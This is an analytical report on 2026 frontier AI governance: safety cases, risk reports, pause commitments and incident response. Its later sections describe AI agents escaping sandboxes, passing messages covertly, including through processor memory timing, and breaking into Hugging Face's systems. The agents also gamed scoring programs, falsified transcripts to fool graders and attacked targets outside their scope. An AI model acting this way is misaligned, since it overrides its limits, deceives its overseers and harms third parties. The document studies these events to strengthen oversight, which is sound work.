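Developers first discussed safety cases mainly as a way to decide whether to release a model, but the incidents of 2026 happened before release, during testing and training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

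Including investigations is a good idea because an incident often disproves a claim in the safety case. In the invented example, an agent that found a route to the internet would disprove the claim in the first row, so the company would have to change the safety case as well as close the route.

OpenAI describes its guidelines as initial and calls a full safety case a "north star" that it is working towards, but it has begun to require something similar in daily work. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that gathering it will delay releases.

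Requiring approval for every agent task prevents a researcher from quietly starting a risky experiment. But a company with thousands of tasks can't write a careful new argument for each, so researchers will probably reuse old ones. Reusing an argument is reasonable for the hundredth run of a familiar experiment, but dangerous when somebody adds a tool or a stronger model and the old approval still seems to apply.

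### Anthropic's risk reports

A safety case usually supports one decision, while Anthropic's risk reports assess the risk from all its models at the time of publication. Anthropic's policy has required these reports since February 2026. Each is meant to explain what the models can do, how those capabilities could lead to harm, how well the safeguards address that harm and how much risk remains overall. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them.

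Anthropic's policy also calls for arguments that resemble safety cases. Once AI systems cross the policy's threshold for sabotage, a developer should make a strong argument that they won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the systems can't do. As they improve, the argument will probably need evidence that they aren't inclined to sabotage, and that access limits, code review and monitoring would stop them if they tried.

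Risk reports also consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A safety case has to show that risk is below an acceptable level, whereas a risk report could conclude that the risk is uncomfortably high but still worth taking. A company may sincerely believe this, especially if it thinks that less careful rivals would otherwise lead AI development. But people outside the company bear much of the risk without having agreed to it, so a report should state its estimate of the risk separately from its judgement that the risk is worth taking. Readers could then accept the estimate and still reject the judgement.

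Anthropic makes a firmer commitment to outside review once a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, promising a review by at least one party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Reviewers will then have to question the evidence itself. Anthropic warns that by that point AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the results.

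### When the developer makes its own case

The developer collects the evidence and chooses the arguments for a safety case, and it loses money if the case is rejected. Buhl and colleagues note that critics in other industries have said safety cases give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and bad ones are hard to detect. Even an honest developer tends to look for evidence that its product is safe and stop looking when it finds some.

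The developer still has good reason to write the safety case. Nobody else knows the system as well, and a regulator that wrote its own would have to get most of the facts from the company. A written argument also gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. In the worked example, a reviewer found the weak point using only the company's figures and some multiplication. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, which implies that someone should be trying to refute them.

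OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
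- Demanding tests do not lead models to do so.
- Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims are worth testing because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and see some of its safety case documents. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

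The main dispute is about how much access independent evaluators get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

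Von Arx has the stronger argument. A claim about what models have done during internal use depends on records that OpenAI keeps and partly selects. An engineer may remember an odd episode that nobody logged, and an assessor would hear about it in a conversation or a Slack message. The publication rules create a similar problem. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

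thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A safety case that relies on monitoring assumes that somebody has switched the monitoring on and reads the alerts, so this is a large omission.

It is also unclear who should have the power to reject a case. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They suggest that the first proof focus on how well people can monitor the model. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Until those questions are answered, developers still judge their own proofs.

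### Whether AI can reach nuclear standards

Even an independent reviewer can judge only the evidence that exists. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could have predicted from the previous one.

In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year or more. Showing from experience alone that a system stays below this level would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, according to the 3/*n* rule. Nuclear engineers don't need to wait that long because they can combine failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers mostly have no such records.

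AI developers also replace their models within months, and OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, a model might perform better because it is being inspected.

Safety cases can still be useful without such numbers if developers keep the claims modest. A company can test a claim such as "these 20 engineers can use this agent on this software for three months, and we expect to miss about one harmful change at most", and it will find out if the claim is wrong, whereas no one can demonstrate that a model will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can widen the claim as it learns more, and it should let a case expire when the model improves. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer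 has to write a new case.

The evidence from other industries is also weaker than the comparison with nuclear power suggests. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues for using them for frontier AI and lists open questions about how to write them. The best reason to require a safety case now is that it forces a company to write down its assumptions before it acts, when a reviewer can still object.

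## Who decides, and when developers pause or hold back a model

A safety case can stop a dangerous project only if someone with the authority to stop it reads the case and is willing to act. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive holds most of that authority and is also responsible for revenue and keeping up with rivals. Other people advise, approve or object, and it matters a great deal whether they do so before or after the decision.

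### Who advises, decides and objects

At OpenAI, staff describe a model's test results in one report and its safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

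The group has expertise but little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Anthropic's internal experts draft its risk reports, and separate reviewers inside the company look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's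 directors, normally receive the report and the decision only after the two officers have given their approval.

The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. This extra check is useful because a company that wants to release a model will find that argument especially tempting. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether the exception applies.

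In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They consider this a fairly easy way to make the company more accountable. Since the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training, it would make sense to require approval for the riskiest training runs too. A board that hears about a deployment afterwards can still withdraw the model from customers, but it can't undo a training run in which an agent has already broken into another company's servers.

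Employees can also object if they have enough information. OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, while most of Anthropic's staff can read the full risk report. Both companies have channels for reporting violations. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one member of the board. These measures don't let an employee block a release, but they make it harder for executives to ignore a warning and later claim there wasn't one.

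Staff can pause an activity briefly without going through the chief executive. Under a rule that OpenAI described in August 2026, its safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert when monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred.

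### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

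In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams now handle biological and cyber risk. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The practical question is whether the new arrangement works as well as a central team.

The Next Web makes a reasonable case for placing specialists among the engineers instead of in a central team. Specialists who work alongside engineers see problems early, whereas people can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them. The drawback is that nobody may be looking at all the risks together. If a model were slightly below the biology threshold, slightly below the cyber threshold and unusually good at hiding what it does, three specialists could each find it acceptable in their own area, while a single team might notice that the combination is worrying.

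The reorganisation did not in itself change who decides, because the framework gives the formal advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group. But the group depends on other staff to bring it evidence. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down its Astra model in early August. A company should name the role that makes such decisions, so that employees know whom to warn and outsiders know whom to question afterwards.

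### What developers promised about pausing

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next danger level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the promise, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

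Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise. Anthropic instead commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The policy defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
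- Every competitor is careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that all the developers who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for their own. It will delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither condition applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and a pause would also be hardest to maintain then. The new conditions therefore require a pause mainly when the company would lose little by pausing. They also favour continuing when the facts are unclear, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

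Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on competitors, such as maintaining its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The new policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. Another is to fund unconventional research into protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its own progress in public. It also says it will try not to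 weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them.

The Roadmap shows outsiders what Anthropic intends to do, which the old policy often left vague. For example, the old policy referred to future "ASL-4" standards but never clearly defined them. But if Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it only has to report the failure and can keep training and releasing models. The Roadmap is a useful work plan, but it can't replace a rule that holds back a model until the work is done.

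OpenAI has had a competitor clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

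OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's conditions in one important way. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it can't establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic may keep going if it can't establish where its rivals stand. OpenAI also has to say publicly when it uses its clause. But OpenAI could easily be "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards, so the main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

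### Whether one developer should pause alone

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Other companies would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

A careful developer's pause could make the world less safe, but only if it makes the remaining companies more dangerous than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a careful developer's next model would add a 2% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and 0.5% with them, while a careless rival's model would add 5%. The total risk is about 7% if the careful developer goes ahead without the safeguards and about 5.5% if it waits for them. The rival's 5% is the same in both cases, so it doesn't justify adding another 1.5 percentage points.

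The pause backfires only if it raises the rival's risk by more than those 1.5 points. That might happen if the careful developer lost its influence over industry standards, or if the rival had been relying on the careful developer's safety research. The argument depends on the size of this effect, which Anthropic does not estimate in its policy.

The length of the pause matters too. OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August 2026 and began releasing Astra 16 days later, so a company can evidently pause briefly without losing its place in the market. Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer pause. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, claims that the strongest security standard for protecting model weights isn't currently achievable, so a company that waited for it might stop for years. Anthropic's argument is therefore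 fairly persuasive about long pauses but weak about short ones.

Anthropic's second reason for the change was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. This is a real problem, but any safety rule that costs money creates the same incentive. Using outside assessors can reduce the incentive while keeping the rule in place.

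The objection to the new policy is that a promise developers can set aside because of competition doesn't bind them, since a frontier developer always has competitors. Williams and Freund add that the old promise made it embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. By pausing, Anthropic would also have shown governments that it considered the danger serious. They doubt that Anthropic would provoke the same reaction by admitting to unacceptable risk in a risk report while defending the release.

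Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. The company says its old policy worked as a "forcing function", meaning that a requirement with consequences made different parts of the company do difficult safety work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. The Roadmap is supposed to have the same effect, and it may, but a public goal without consequences is a weaker incentive than the possibility of a halt.

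A conditional promise can bind a company if outsiders can check whether the condition applies, so the objection goes too far in treating every such promise as empty. For example, journalists and regulators can to some extent enforce a promise to keep a safeguard unless the company publicly shows that a rival has released a comparable model without it. A promise to pause if the company is confident that it has a significant lead is harder to check, because it depends on what executives believe about other companies' secret projects.

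Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That preference seems right, but Anthropic could also have promised a limited pause, such as three months, after which it would have to publish its reasons for continuing. This would put little of its competitive position at risk and give governments and other developers some time to respond.

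### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI paused or held back work several times in 2026. In an early case, it paused staff access to the long-task model described in the previous section, then later restored it under continued monitoring. The larger pauses came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting or releasing |
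|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Astra's release, and any work on Astra that fell short of new controls | The judgement on 7 August that Critical capability was possible | Release began on 3 September; work resumed task by task | More secure systems for each task, and safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient for release |
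| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days, until 1 October | Fixes for weaknesses found in tests, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no live internet access |

The August pause stopped OpenAI's largest training run, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI used some of the smaller runs to study how its models behaved before it restarted the largest one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work came at great cost and delayed research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

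OpenAI tied the restart to its safeguards and set no date in advance. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements. This is better than a fixed two-week pause, which could end with the problem unsolved. However, the company both wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them.

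OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. But on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, it found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The August improvements had not made the research environment secure enough to prevent another breach, though they were probably still worth making, and monitoring did raise an alert.

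OpenAI's next pause was broader, and its test for restarting was more demanding. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company told teams of AI agents to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. In one experiment, the agents passed information between separate environments without a network connection, using tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. They also found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these flaws allowed agents to escape and reach the live internet.

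OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, with its models working from stored copies of web pages. It reported that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could also hide from its monitors. This is stronger evidence than a review on paper, because the testers tried to prove the safeguards inadequate. But it covers only the attacks those agents found in a short time, and a more capable model might find others.

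Outsiders had not confirmed all the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. A planner could improve on this by making outside verification a condition for restarting.

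#### Astra and the rule for Critical models

A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a stricter rule, however. When a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework does not include that standard. OpenAI expected to add to the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026.

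OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and it announced on the same day that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. This arguably followed the rule, since the company had specified stronger controls in August. But it was writing the standard while it needed to apply it, with a major product waiting. A developer should decide what would end a halt before it has a model to halt, when it is under less pressure to choose requirements it can meet quickly.

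OpenAI also relied heavily on its own evidence that Astra would stay within its limits. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

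The UK AI Security Institute's simulation, described in the previous section, produced the opposite result, with Astra attacking targets outside its assignment more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so those safeguards do not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the tests presented different situations, and Astra had learned to avoid such attacks more reliably in some situations than in others. The people who approve a release should therefore see results from tests that the developer did not design, especially if the developer built its own test around the last incident.

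OpenAI later held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The reported reason was therefore the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability. A framework based only on capability thresholds could miss such a problem, because a model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still be more likely to exceed its limits. By November, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2.

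#### Anthropic's halts

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic took the view that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 31 August, less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own halts in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

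Anthropic halted particular activities, which may be compatible with its claim that it did not need a broad training pause. The halts also show that a company may still stop dangerous work without a general promise to pause. But outsiders can't tell from such cases whether the company would stop if the work were central to its next product and a competitor were about to release its own.

### Calls to slow the whole industry

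If one company is afraid to pause alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. By August 2026, frontier developers had adopted the milder word "pacing" and joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, and OpenAI was also pausing some work. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

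Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

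The proposal follows from Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If all the leading developers slow down by the same amount, none of them loses its position, and each gains time to improve its safeguards. But every company would have to trust the others not to train a stronger model in secret. Evaluators inside the companies could help only if they could see the largest training runs and every leading developer took part. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the part each can carry out alone, but coordinating the pace will be much harder.

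Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security. There is some evidence for his view, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back work in 2026 without an agreement among them. But the delays of known length lasted from 11 days to several weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would accept a six-month delay while its competitors continued.

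The US government opposed a slowdown. In late September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Without government support, a slowdown would depend on a voluntary agreement among developers, and a developer that broke it could gain a lead over the others.

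## Responding when an AI agent breaks its limits: developers' incident plans

When safeguards fail, staff need to know who should do what. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices on 16 October 2026 that set this out stage by stage. Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation, 3 and 4 detection, 5 and 6 response, 7 recovery, and 8 to 10 reporting.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a useful test case because OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, and something went wrong at almost every stage. The agencies wrote their advice after the break-in, so OpenAI could not have followed it at the time, and it may fit this case better than the next one.

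### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as a significant and uninstructed breach of an operator's limits. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", National Law Review reports. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder may have breached a limit if it emails a customer instead, even if nobody wrote "do not email customers".

One event can be a control incident for the company whose agent caused it and an ordinary cyber incident for the company whose systems were the target. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to remove an intruder, while OpenAI had to find out which agents were involved, stop them and work out why they had done it. NIST is considering a similar split in its general incident guide, with one part for cyber incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk.

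The definitions also help to show when OpenAI's trouble began. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent in training that, on 8 May, could not open the files it needed for a task and tried to get around the block on internet access. The attempt failed, but it was a near miss because it carried a foreseeable risk of an incident. By 26 May, other agents had got around the block. That looks like a control incident, and it came more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

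| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and eventually reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
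| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
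| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model family involved |

### What OpenAI's preparations assumed

The agencies advise operators to give agents only the access a task needs, allow connections only to approved addresses, build ways to stop agents quickly, and rehearse. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

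OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it was relying heavily on isolation. A shared internal service supplied the agents with software packages and was meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents used it to make contact with each other and to reach the internet. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

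That understanding contained at least two mistaken assumptions: that agents working in separate environments would stay separate, and that the tasks were possible. Some tasks were impossible by accident, and the agents that received them were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. Checking whether a task can be solved is not always easy, but it probably takes less work than containing hundreds of agents that are trying to get around the task.

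### Who noticed, and who didn't

To detect incidents, the agencies recommend defining each agent's limits and then monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their records. Operators can also plant "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

OpenAI was not monitoring the behaviour of the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model, an internal prototype, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

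A company that monitors only the models it considers dangerous will miss any dangerous model it has misjudged as safe. It is safer to monitor every agent that can run code or use a network, regardless of how dangerous it seems. OpenAI already had suitable software. When it later ran the automatic reviewer from its own products on some of the July records, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

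Ordinary security tools raised alerts. After the one on 27 June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but one likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, so an attack on the wrong system can look like normal work. Planners can reduce this confusion by listing the systems the agents may attack before each test, so that responders can check the target of an attack against the list.

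The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked out the service. Staff had already seen agents exchanging messages in May and June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the messages or understand their significance. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes that, although better isolation would have helped, OpenAI also had weeks of warnings it could have acted on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

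Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and the next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

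The activity that triggered the 19 July alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered the attack partly by luck. It might have taken longer to do so if its agents had not touched OpenAI's own systems.

### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

The agencies' response practices include automatically stopping the agents involved, cancelling any passwords they obtained, pausing similar agents and rebuilding affected systems. Investigators should keep the model's weights and tamper-resistant records of what it did, including actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI system that helps should come from a different model family.

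Cybersecurity responders often begin by disconnecting an infected computer, but an AI agent may be working through several connected services at once, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* also notes that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If nobody saved the records, investigators may never see the behaviour again.

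OpenAI moved quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked the test and cut off network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family and restricted access to its weights. They then found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

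Containment therefore began within about a day of the alert, but finding every known version of the model took nine more days. A complete, current list of where each model is running would have shortened the search, and a developer can prepare one before an incident.

### Restarting too soon

Practice 7 covers recovery. Before agents resume work, the operator should fix the flaws they exploited, rebuild from clean copies, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, and record the remaining risk.

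OpenAI's worst mistake in July probably came during recovery, when it resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Over the previous two days, it had taken the compromised service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and stopped giving new work the shared password. But it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new weaknesses, and it was still not monitoring the model's behaviour. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and later used a separate, previously unknown flaw to get past the network controls.

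The agencies add a precaution they call "training-safe recovery" for incidents during training. The repair should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model only when a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

This may also be relevant to the July break-in, since the agents that drove it came from a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. The timing doesn't prove that the model learned the behavior there, but it is a good reason to examine a training run before using its results. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. All three had been present in May, so planners should not assume the combination is rare.

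### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

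The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to find an answer key. Some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task. They also divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that collected information for the others. Together they made progress that no single agent could have made. An incident plan that stops only the agent named in an alert would therefore have let the others continue the attack.

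Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, replacing the actions they took with different ones. The changes were small and meant to fool the scoring program. But a falsified transcript can also mislead an investigator, so developers need records that agents cannot change.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than a thousand transcripts, many far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, apart from cases they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording.

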